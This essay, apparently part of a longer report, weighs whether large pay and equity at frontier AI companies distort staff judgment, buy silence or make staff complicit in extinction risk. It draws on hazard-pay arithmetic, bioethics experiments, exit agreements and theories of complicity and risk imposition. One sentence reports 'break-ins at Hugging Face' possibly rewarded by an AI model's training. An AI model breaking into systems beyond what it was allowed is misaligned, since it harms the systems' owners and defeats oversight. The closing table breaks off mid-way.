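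Hazard pay is defensible if the workers who receive it understand the danger, can refuse the work and are themselves the people at risk. It also rewards employers for improving safety, because workers will accept a smaller premium for safer work. *Compensation for cures* defends a similar premium for volunteers in challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect people with a disease. The bioethicist Christine Grady has argued against using large payments to make up for risk, because they can distort judgment. Experimenters have since tested whether they do, for instance in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*.

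Even people who accept hazard pay on an oil rig or in a clinic can't extend the argument to third-party risk. Suppose one person's work on a frontier model adds one in a billion to the chance that all 8 billion people die. At $10 million a life:

The worker's own share: 1/1,000,000,000 × $10,000,000 = $0.01

Everyone's share: 8,000,000,000 × $0.01 = $80,000,000

The right hazard pay for the worker is one cent. The total of $80 million corresponds to an average of eight deaths, but in fact either nobody dies or everybody does. Paying the worker $80 million wouldn't compensate the other people at risk, because they would still receive nothing. Hazard pay also gives the employer almost no reason to make the model safer, because the most it could save on this worker is a cent.

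A company could in theory offer everyone a cent to accept a small risk, but compensating everyone soon becomes impossible as the risk grows. Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than annual US output per person. Paying that much to 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. The company also could not wait and pay damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

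Even if a company could afford the payments, making them would not mean that anyone had agreed to the risk. The oil worker's $1,000 helps to justify the risk because the worker could have turned it down. If someone puts a cheque through a neighbour's letterbox and then starts storing explosives next door, the neighbour has not given permission.

People impose small risks on strangers without asking, for example by driving, and a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. But we justify the danger a delivery van poses to pedestrians by the speed limit, the driving test and compulsory insurance, and by the fact that pedestrians get deliveries too, not by the driver's wages. If the risk from frontier AI is acceptable, it will have to be for the same kind of reason.

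### What the $80 million figure leaves out

The one-in-a-billion figure is an illustration, and the real number could be far higher or lower. If 10,000 people contributed equally to raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would add one in a million, and the cost of each person's share would be $80 billion. Dividing the risk equally is crude, though, because a chief scientist and a receptionist don't make the same difference. A person's share may also be much smaller if someone else would have done the same work.

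The calculation also applies an American value of a life to everyone. Governments of poorer countries often use lower values, partly because people with less money can pay less for safety, which is a bad reason to count their deaths as less important. At $1 million a life, the total would be $8 million. Including people who might be born in the future would raise the total, perhaps enormously. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they count only the present generation.

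Some critics reject the method altogether. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using the number in arguments about existential risk because governments use it inconsistently and only in specific circumstances. The number is also based on how people trade money against small risks to their own lives, so it may not apply to an event that would also kill their children and friends and end everything they hoped would outlast them. And a low expected cost will not persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives for profit.

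These are good reasons not to treat $80 million as the true price of anyone's work. They matter less when comparing the worker with everyone else. If every life has the same value, the worker's share of the total is one part in 8 billion, whether that value is $1 million or $10 million.

The calculation also leaves out benefits. If a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the same arithmetic gives a gain of $80 million, and the researcher's own share is again one cent. Other AI work might save lives by speeding up medicine. Jones notes his earlier finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

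Jones uses the value of life to ask how much society should spend on making AI safer. According to Stanford GSB (2026), the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of national output across 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In about a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't have worked. So the $80 million doesn't necessarily count as a benefit just because the job has "safety" in its title.

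### A researcher offered $100 million

Suppose a company offers a researcher $100 million over four years. The offer isn't coercive, because refusing it leaves the researcher no worse off. It doesn't seem exploitative either. Whether it is improper depends mostly on why the researcher would otherwise turn the job down.

For a researcher who already builds similar models for a rival, the money may change little except the employer. If a university researcher is reluctant because they don't want to move house or manage a team, the money overcomes an ordinary reluctance, as good pay often does. But Grant and Sugarman's objection applies fully if the researcher has refused because the work seems too dangerous to other people, and the company keeps raising the offer until the researcher accepts.

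A researcher can check whether the pay is an improper inducement by asking whether they would take the same job at an ordinary salary. If they would, the high pay is not why they are taking part. Otherwise, they should work out what the extra money is making up for, since higher pay doesn't make a model less dangerous to other people.

Al and colleagues also suggest checking whether the person would feel alienated from the decision after reflecting on how they came to make it. They propose regret and dropout rates as rough measures. Those measures would work less well in AI companies, because vesting pays unhappy people to stay and a fall in the share price could cause plenty of regret that has nothing to do with ethics.

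### An administrator with options

Suppose an administrator joined Anthropic in 2024 on $165,000 a year and still has 4,000 unvested options with an exercise price of $1.30. At the offer price of $83, the options would be worth $326,800, or about two years' salary. Nobody could have counted on that gain in 2024, so the original job offer was not irresistible.

Employees are under more pressure to stay than they were to join. Grant and Sugarman discuss an arrangement in medicine similar to vesting, the completion bonus, which volunteers receive only if they remain to the end of a study. They see no problem with it for a series of simple questionnaires but are suspicious of it for repeated biopsies. When volunteers drop out, they warn researchers who may be asking too much, and a bonus designed to keep them removes that warning. Vesting could deprive an AI company of the same kind of warning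 by keeping employees who have lost confidence in what it is doing.

Companies use vesting for ordinary reasons, such as keeping staff from leaving for a competitor, and an administrator who is happy with the work has no reason to object. But if an administrator comes to think the company is endangering the public, the options reward them for acting against their conscience.

### A contractor who needs the rent

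The offer to the contractor is much smaller, say $50 an hour to write problems for training a model, but may be harder to refuse. Rather than call the offer coercive, it seems better to say that poverty limits the contractor's choices and that the company is making an offer within those limits. Some ethicists call an offer coercive whenever the person has no reasonable alternative, but by that standard, a surgeon who offers a dying patient the only operation that could help would be coercing the patient. An intermediary who threatened to withhold money the contractor had already earned would be coercing the contractor.

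People can decide to join a study because they need the money and still be choosing rationally. In the study by Chi and colleagues, researchers in Kenya infected healthy adults with malaria, monitored them in a residence for up to 25 days and treated those who fell ill. The volunteers received about $20 a day, a rate based on minimum-wage guidance and on what local representatives had received for residential training. Payment was one of the main reasons people joined, and one volunteer asked where else she would have got the money. But volunteers also said they trusted the institution, wanted to help develop a vaccine and saw malaria as an everyday illness that doctors could easily treat.

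For many contractors, what might be wrong is better described as exploitation than as improper inducement. The tests are whether the company or intermediary uses the contractor's need to impose terms that someone with other options would reject, and whether it keeps an unfair share of the value. Unpaid hours spent waiting for tasks or redoing rejected work are evidence of exploitation. A low rate alone doesn't prove it, but contractors can be exploited even when they willingly accept the terms, because exploited people often gain something from the deal.

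It matters whether the problem is undue inducement or exploitation, because people worried about the first want to lower the payment, while people worried about the second want to raise it. *Benefits to research subjects in international trials* (2006) examines this alleged conflict in medical research. Cutting the pay of a contractor who earns $50 an hour and has rent to pay would be a perverse way to protect their judgment.

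Higher pay would not fix every problem, though. The Belmont Report says that valid consent requires information and comprehension as well as voluntariness. A chemist who can't find out what a question is for lacks information that might determine whether they take the task. If the task does endanger the public, paying the chemist properly is fair to the chemist but doesn't help anyone else.

### Does the pay matter at all?

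Someone might object that money is a distraction, because whether work is permissible doesn't depend on what it pays. A surgeon may earn a fortune from a useful operation without doing anything wrong, and a volunteer who helps terrorists build a weapon does wrong even if the work is unpaid. Grant and Sugarman similarly argue that if the risk in a medical study is too high, it is wrong to ask anyone to take it, with or without payment.

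This reply is correct about the work itself. It refutes both the argument that AI researchers must be doing something wrong because they are so rich and the idea that a researcher makes the work safer by accepting a pay cut. Grant and Sugarman do think that some acts become suspect when people do them for gain, and they contrast a mercenary with a soldier who volunteers to defend his country. But that contrast is more about the soldiers than about the danger to civilians, which is no lower when the soldier is unpaid.

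The reply is less useful to the many people considering these jobs who don't yet know whether the work is permissible. They have to weigh uncertain evidence knowing that if they decide it is permissible, they can take the job and become rich. The money isn't evidence either way, but it gives them a reason to want that conclusion.

Pay can't make a wrong act right, but needing the money can sometimes excuse a person in the sense of making them less to blame. A contractor who suspects that a task is harmful and completes it to avoid eviction still does wrong if the suspicion is correct, but we should blame them less, and more of the blame may belong to the company that relied on their need. A researcher who could live comfortably without the $100 million doesn't have this excuse and can better afford to turn the job down.

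## Whether high pay distorts judgment or buys silence

High pay can change who applies to an AI company, what staff believe about the danger, whether they stay and whether they speak out. Evidence about one effect is often of little use in judging the others. For example, an engineer who keeps quiet until their next shares vest may still judge the risk accurately, while a colleague who talks freely about the risk may underestimate it because of the money.

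### Who applies

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, which can include an awkward question about money. One applicant told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a fixed script. Two former employees said the question was not always part of the interview, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025.

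According to an unnamed source, Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) describes his concern as whether the company can keep people committed to its mission. The workforce has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024, so most staff arrived after the company had begun to look promising. Earlier recruits had less reason to expect a fortune, since Anthropic had sales of only about $41 million in 2023 (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*).

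The interview question is probably a weak filter, because candidates can easily give the right answer without meaning it. Some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, Fore reports, and a coach can easily warn them about the question. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If Anthropic rejects people for saying so, it may lose some honest candidates and hire people who are better at pretending. Its refusal to negotiate individual pay offers is a more demanding test for anyone who could earn more elsewhere.

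Researchers who think the work is indefensible mostly don't apply, whatever the salary. So even if everyone at a frontier AI company were sincere, their agreement that the work is acceptable would be weak evidence that it is.

### Whether payment makes people careless about risk

Bioethicists worry that large payments stop people from taking risks seriously. Scott Halpern and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in two real medical trials and published the results in 2021. One trial compared ways of quitting smoking, and the other was meant to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly offered each eligible patient nothing, a smaller sum or a larger sum for joining.

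| Trial | People | Agreed with no payment | Agreed with smaller payment | Agreed with larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 654 | 21.8% | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 642 | 45.4% | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Patients also rated the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If money makes people careless, perceived risk should deter them less when the payment is larger. The researchers found no sign of this in either trial and could rule out an effect larger than the margin they had set. Larger offers also did not significantly change how long patients spent on the risk sections of the consent form or how well they understood the trial.

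The smoking trial is the better evidence because its $500 offer more than doubled the share of people who joined, apparently without weakening their sense of risk. The payments in the walking trial didn't raise enrolment, so they had little chance to distort anyone's decision.

Halpern, quoted in The Hospitalist, limited the conclusion to moderate payments in low-risk trials. Frontier AI work meets neither condition. The median equity grant for newly hired senior research scientists, $4.09 million, is about 8,000 times the largest payment in Halpern's trials, and the work may put everyone's life at risk.

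A large payment can even make people more wary. *Informative inducement* (Cryder, London and colleagues, 2010) reports three online experiments that varied the payment for joining potentially risky studies. People thought the better-paid studies were riskier. Cynthia Cryder told St. Louis Public Radio that they also considered the information about those studies more carefully.

Another experiment suggests that this caution depends on having attention to spare. People offered nothing spent an average of 38 seconds looking at risk information, while those offered £1,000 spent 304 seconds. When participants had to do an extra mental task at the same time, the pattern reversed, with 133 seconds for no payment and 49 seconds for £1,000. The researchers cautioned that the findings need replication. If they hold up, high pay could make staff who are rushing to finish an AI model less likely to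 examine its risks closely.

The reassuring finding that high pay makes volunteers warier may not carry over to AI. Volunteers seem to treat high pay as a warning because they expect researchers to pay more for a more dangerous study. AI candidates can instead attribute it to competition for qualified staff, which Anthropic's own prospectus calls exceptionally intense, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. An employer also doesn't have to pay an engineer much extra for endangering strangers, as the one-cent hazard pay showed, so candidates can learn almost nothing about that danger from the size of the offer.

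### Judgment when one answer pays better

Research on self-serving bias applies more closely to AI staff than research on medical volunteers, who make one decision after reading a consent form. AI staff form their opinions over years, from ambiguous evidence, while they own shares that are worth more if the company keeps going.

In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants read the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured rider and the other the driver. Each privately predicted how much a judge would award, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. The riders predicted larger awards than the drivers did. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs who learned their roles afterwards.

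Participants had a financial reason to predict honestly, and the bias appeared anyway. The difference in timing suggests that having a side changed how they read the evidence. AI engineers learn about most new cases of models misbehaving after taking the job, when they already have a side.

Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily help. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 if the other person knew about the conflict. Some advisers may have exaggerated on purpose, so the experiment measures biased advice better than biased belief. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports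 that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, invited viewers to be suspicious because the lab pays her. Her candour is admirable, but viewers still have to guess how far to discount what she says.

These experiments used small sums and lasted minutes or hours. AI staff have much more money at stake, but they also have more expertise, more time to think and colleagues who argue with them. It is reasonable to expect some bias in the same direction, but the laboratory results can't show how large it would be.

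Anthropic's staff give alarming estimates of the risk from AI, which would be hard to explain if equity simply made people think AI was safe. The money may instead bias their belief that the world is safer with their company in the race. Someone can believe this and still put the chance of extinction above 10%. That estimate alone might lead them to quit, but the belief about the company gives them a reason to stay and keep their shares. The belief is also harder to test than the estimate, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without that company. In a syndicated column on NDTV, unnamed former Anthropic employees said the house view on existential risk was difficult to contradict.

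One Anthropic employee with equity argued, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, that the money is a minor influence. The employee reported hardly ever thinking about the value of their shares when arguing internally for something commercially costly. They thought that a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgment far more, and that even the choice between living in Berkeley and San Francisco probably matters more than equity. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted this.

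The employee may be right about the influence of surroundings. Yoshua Bengio, who spent his career at a university, has admitted to motivated reasoning about AI risk, so people can want their life's work to be harmless even without stock options.

The same comment explains why giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict. The employee had made a binding pledge to give half the equity to charity, but colleagues with similar charitable aims held far more equity. Anthropic's success would therefore fund causes the employee cared about even if the employee owned nothing. Someone who expects the money to save lives may be more reluctant to forgo it than someone who would spend it on luxuries.

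Staff bias could also affect how the company is run. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for more tests. They have not done this, and staff shareholders could just as well side with the trust.

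### Why people stay

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in May 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

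Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's enormous offers in 2025 and said that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He credits the mission for this, and said Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought. But Anthropic's staff already held shares that were rising fast, so they could care about money and still turn Meta down. For some of them, staying may have been the more profitable choice.

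After the listing, Andrew Benson of Hill, the marketplace that estimated the number of Anthropic millionaires, gave a more mercenary explanation. He told CNN that very few staff had left and that they understood what they could be giving up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

The attrition figures count a researcher who stays for the mission the same as one who stays until shares vest, so we can't tell from them whether Amodei or Benson is right. Many people presumably have both motives and couldn't say whether either alone would make them stay. SignalFire's two-year periods ended between 2023 and early 2025, when Anthropic's shares were hard to sell and worth far less than they are now. The fortunes of November 2026 therefore can't have kept those people there, although the hope of a fortune might have. Google DeepMind's nearly identical figure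 also suggests that a company can keep its staff without the prospect of a hugely lucrative listing.

Low attrition is weaker evidence of conviction in 2026 than it used to be, because leaving now costs employees much more. Better evidence would be how many people leave just after a large grant vests, and how many stay when they have little left to vest.

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, and his first equity would have vested after six, he told Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026). He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticised in the same announcement. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, since it cost him money, but one person's willingness to leave doesn't show how many others feel unable to.

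### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vesting rewards people for staying but doesn't stop them from talking after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork restricted what departing employees could say. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking them to promise never to criticise it and not to reveal the promise. Those who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Because they already owned the equity, this was closer to a threat than to an offer of money for silence.

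Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, though he expected that refusing would cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It also removed the promise not to criticise from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual.

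The threat could have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because people who feared losing their savings had a reason to sign and keep quiet. Outsiders can't tell how many signers had anything alarming to report. Some probably had no complaints and signed as a formality.

Without such an agreement, a former employee who owns shares still loses money if a warning lowers the price. That loss is usually small. Suppose the hypothetical engineer with 10,000 vested options speaks out and Anthropic's shares fall by 1% from the offer price of $83:

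10,000 × $0.83 = $8,300

One engineer's warning would rarely move the share price of a trillion-dollar company even that far. Dismissal is a bigger threat to a current employee, and this engineer would lose the unvested options, worth $817,000 at the same price. The share price gives a founder with 235 million shares a much stronger reason to keep quiet, since a 1% fall would cost the founder about $195 million.

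### Well-paid people who speak anyway

Hubinger and Marks warned of extinction while working for Anthropic, two months before its listing, and more than 1,300 AI company staff signed the July letter. Marks also wrote that developers continue despite the risk because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He added that many staff desperately want to slow down.

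Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. He told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade found its interviewees partly through its own contacts, and safety team members are overrepresented, as SMARTmania notes. The interviews can't show how common such views are, because they don't include people who prefer to keep quiet.

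These cases show that high pay does not always buy silence. They are weaker evidence of independence at Anthropic, where warning about extinction means agreeing with the chief executive and the company's prospectus. Contradicting an employer takes more courage. Hubinger came closer to doing so when he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Coxon did so outright when he called the company irresponsible, but only as he was leaving.

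Fear for their careers can also silence people who have no equity. The applicant who described Anthropic's interview question asked Mills for anonymity because speaking openly might hurt their job prospects. A contractor who depends on an intermediary for next month's tasks has a similar reason not to complain, and far less money to fall back on.

### When wealth makes leaving easier

Unvested equity gives employees a reason to stay at a company, but money from equity they have sold can make it easier to leave. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank can resign without a new job, pay a lawyer and spend a year unemployed, while one with no savings may need to find work first. Another million also matters less to someone who is already rich, so a large unvested grant may influence a wealthy early employee less than a modest one influences a recent recruit.

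Paper wealth gives employees less of this freedom than headlines suggest. A typical San Francisco home sold for $1.7 million in October, IBTimes UK reports, so an employee with $1 million in shares could not buy one outright even before tax. The lock-up still prevents Anthropic's staff from selling most of their shares, so few have been able to find out whether being rich makes them more willing to leave.

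If resignations do rise next year, it will be hard to tell why from the numbers alone. Once they have enough money to quit, some people will leave in protest and others will retire. A resignation is much easier to interpret when the person gives up equity and explains why in public, as Coxon did.

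## What makes someone complicit in a dangerous project

People are complicit in a wrong when they share responsibility for it by contributing to what others do. Few people at a frontier AI company decide whether to release a model, so if a release wrongs the public, most of the staff are at worst complicit in it. Philosophers disagree about how much a complicit person must contribute and what they must know or intend. AI makes the problem harder because the wrong, if there is one, is exposing people to a risk that may never turn into harm.

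### Helping, profiting and standing by

Suppose a factory owner tells a driver to dump toxic waste in a river, and the driver does it. Both have done wrong themselves. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) call them co-principals and hold each fully responsible. A mechanic who knows what the truck is for and keeps it running is complicit, because he contributes to the dumping without carrying it out.

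The owner's daughter, who inherits the profits years later, benefits from the harm but was not an accomplice, because she did not contribute to it. She may still owe the victims something. A neighbour who sees the truck and says nothing has failed to prevent harm. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) calls this acquiescence and holds that it can still leave someone with a duty to act. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema, 2016) also reserves the word "accomplice" for people who perform a contributing act. It holds that accomplices are often responsible for the outcome of the wrongdoing, and distinguishes this from being tainted by the wrongdoing.

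An AI engineer with equity both contributes to the project and benefits from it. Giving the shares to charity ends the personal benefit but doesn't undo the work. Someone who buys the company's shares from another investor on the Nasdaq may profit from the same work but has contributed almost nothing to it, since the company receives none of the money.

### Kutz on doing one's part

In February 1945, hundreds of British bombers started a firestorm in Dresden that killed tens of thousands of people. Any one crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned even without them. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, none of those crews is accountable for the firestorm.

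In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz (2000) rejects that conclusion and holds everyone who intentionally took part in the raid accountable. His test is whether someone has a "participatory intention", meaning that they intend to do their part in something a group does together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, illustrates this with Kutz's example of a picnic, where one friend buys wine and another buys cheese, each for the picnic they will share. On Kutz's view, an airman who can't say "I burned Dresden" can still say "we did", and is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference I make".

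Employees often deny having any such intention. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company uses them in land mines as well as consumer goods. For Kutz, it is enough that the engineer keeps working with the company, even though the engineer may doubt its aims. He also imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university lab funded by the Defense Department, who researches technology with likely military uses. Miriam says she just works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

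Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She asks instead whether the description is consistent with the rules and aims of the institution that gives the person their role. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration-camp officers for corruption and murder. However sincere he was, his role was based on the norms of the SS. The comparison with an AI company is remote, but the test is useful because it doesn't rely on people's reports of their own motives. A researcher who says "I just do science" has to explain how that is consistent with a job whose purpose is to build a product.

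Under Kutz's test, everyone who participates intentionally is accountable in some form, but not everyone is equally guilty. The appropriate response depends on a person's position and their relation to the victims.

### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of blame

In their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require neither a shared purpose nor a joint act. Knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong is enough, provided the contribution could make a causal difference. They then measure the blame:

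blame = f(badness of the wrong, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

However large their contribution, a person is to blame for complicity only if they acted voluntarily, knew the act could contribute to what someone else was doing, and knew that this was wrong. Someone who could and should have known counts as knowing. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists factors that affect the size of a contribution, including how central it is, how close it is to the wrong, whether it is reversible and whether the person helped with the planning. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse, but someone who hates that purpose can still be to blame.

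An accomplice can also deserve more blame than the person who commits the wrong. In one of the book's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim's act is worse, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress.

The formula gives only *pro tanto* blame, which other considerations may outweigh. Stanbury and colleagues apply it to a doctor at a fertility clinic that advertises expensive extras with little evidence behind them. The clinic's board has a policy of encouraging doctors to use these extras routinely. The doctor didn't write the policy but knows about it, and the clinic can't sell most of the extras without doctors, so a doctor who offers them is complicit. Whether the doctor is to blame overall depends on how they respond. Acceptable responses include challenging the policy, reducing their part in it, or openly justifying their role while raising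 concerns, but a token gesture isn't enough. By the same reasoning, an AI employee could have a duty to object without having a duty to quit.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians had been working on the same problem for centuries. *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* builds on the definitions of Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century moralist. In formal cooperation, a person shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, which is always wrong. In material cooperation, a person helps the wrongdoer without sharing that intention. This is permissible if the act is acceptable in itself and the person has a legitimate reason strong enough to justify it, given how grave the wrong is and how closely the act assists it. For example, a grocer who sells food to a glutton cooperates materially with gluttony, but selling the food is generally considered acceptable.

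Someone who helps with a wrong and intends it as a means to her own goal cooperates formally, not materially, even if she dislikes the wrong. For example, Christine, who runs a temp agency, wins a contract by arranging for an escort service to supply a client with prostitutes. She finds the arrangement repugnant, but her cooperation is formal because she intends it as a means to the contract.

People can also drift from one kind of cooperation to the other. Helen, a secretary, types letters that she knows contain lies. At first this may be acceptable material cooperation. Her cooperation becomes formal when, hoping to get ahead, she suggests a change that makes a lie more convincing. If she later learns that the lies are essential to a grossly immoral business, her reasons for typing them may no longer be good enough, but by then she likes the job and has had several pay rises.

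How good a reason someone needs to stay also depends on their alternatives. A programmer whose work assists a fraud has less reason to stay if they can easily find another decent job. A sixty-year-old who can't otherwise support a family has more reason to stay than one who can afford to retire. A millionaire researcher therefore needs a better justification than a contractor who does the same work to pay the rent.

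### A wrong that may never do harm

If a frontier model never kills anyone, could the people who built it still have wronged someone? Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, raises this question with a starker case, in which one person plays Russian roulette on another, who is asleep. The gun doesn't fire, and the sleeper never finds out.

Smith argues that this looks like a violation of the sleeper's rights, although it did no harm. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could fairly punish it. *Is risk a harm?* sets out a related argument that two people who take the same unjustified risk are equally blameworthy even if only one of them kills somebody, because the difference between them is luck. On that view, an AI company can't clear itself by pointing out that no one has been harmed yet.

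Some philosophers go further and say that a risk takes something from people even when they don't notice it. According to a review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk, which limits their freedom even if they never step on one. The reviewer objects that a risk may leave people's choices unchanged and only make a bad result more likely. The roulette case seems more convincing than either side of this dispute, because the sleeper has a complaint whether or not anyone can say what they lost.

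*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) discusses the objection that a right against all risk would rule out ordinary life. Making toast, for example, creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, but nobody has a right to forbid it. One reply is that people have a right only against risks above some threshold, say one in 500,000. Smith answers with a version of Russian roulette in which the player first picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of them loaded. The chance of death falls to one in 600,000, below the threshold, but the game still seems outrageous.

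Thresholds also give odd results when many people share a risk. Smith borrows a case in which someone can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand risk to a single neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million risk to each of a million people downstream. With a threshold between those two figures, only dumping in the pond would violate anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

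Extinction differs from the river case because either everyone dies or nobody does. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore a 1% chance of death for each person, which is far above the threshold. One worker's share of that risk might be only one in a billion, far below it. Applying the threshold could therefore lead us to condemn the company but clear every employee. This is the same problem as in the Dresden case, and Kutz's solution seems right here too, at least for people who knowingly build the model. The risk to compare with the threshold is the one they create together.

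Smith proposes considering how normal the harm would be as well as how probable. If the toaster burns down the building, that calls for an explanation, such as a faulty wire, but if the player happens to pick the loaded revolver and it fires, nothing has malfunctioned. The break-ins at Hugging Face partly resemble the revolver, since OpenAI's training may have rewarded the behaviour that led to them. Extinction would take many further steps, and experts disagree about how abnormal those would be.

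### Tests for acceptable risk

All useful technology imposes some risk on people who didn't ask for it, so defenders of AI can fairly ask what makes its risks different. The most obvious answer is that the people exposed haven't consented, though requiring everyone's consent would rule out even driving. Philosophers have tried asking what people would accept under ideal conditions, but people with different attitudes to risk might never agree on a rule.

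The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) suggests that fair exchange could help justify exposing people to risk. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each also gets to drive. Exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. AI might pass this test if its benefits in medicine, education and cheaper services reached almost everyone. It would fail for people who bear the same risk of extinction as a shareholder but get little in return.

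The precautionary principle in European law allows measures against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but have not proved. This weakens the argument that developers may carry on until critics prove that AI could kill everyone. The principle doesn't specify which measures to take, and it doesn't require a ban on everything suspected of being dangerous.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports the levels of lethal risk that people usually accept. The most common proposals for a limit are one death per 100,000 or per million people exposed, and he found it difficult to find any above one in 10,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates for 2030 concerned a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If everyone were equally likely to be among the dead, each person's risk would be at least:

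Rapid progress: 1% × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

Slow progress: 0.08% × 1/10 = 1 in 12,500

The estimate for the rapid scenario is ten times Hansson's highest figure. The estimate for the slow scenario is just below that figure but well above the common limits. Hansson stresses that these limits describe what people accept, not what they ought to accept. The estimates also cover AI as a whole, so one company's share would be smaller.

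A lawful authority could settle some of these disputes by setting and enforcing a limit, as regulators do in aviation. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would probably require precautions if there were a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years, but that comparable mechanisms for AI are undeveloped or missing. Legal permission would help a company's case but wouldn't be enough to justify its work. The fertility clinic may also be acting legally, and one government can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of people in other countries.

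Frontier AI development currently does badly on consent and authority, and its benefits are real but uneven. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can still reasonably conclude that the work is acceptable. That conclusion is very hard to defend if the chance of catastrophe is more than 10%, as Hubinger estimates.

### Four people at one company

A company's staff can be complicit only if its next model imposes an unjustified risk on the public, because if the risk is acceptable, there is no wrong to be complicit in. If the risk is unjustified, the two accounts differ on the staff's complicity.

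| Person | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Accountable, whatever difference one engineer makes | Heavily to blame, perhaps as a co-principal |
| Safety researcher whose work lets the model ship | Accountable for the release | Complicit if the work makes release possible, though its benefits may outweigh this |
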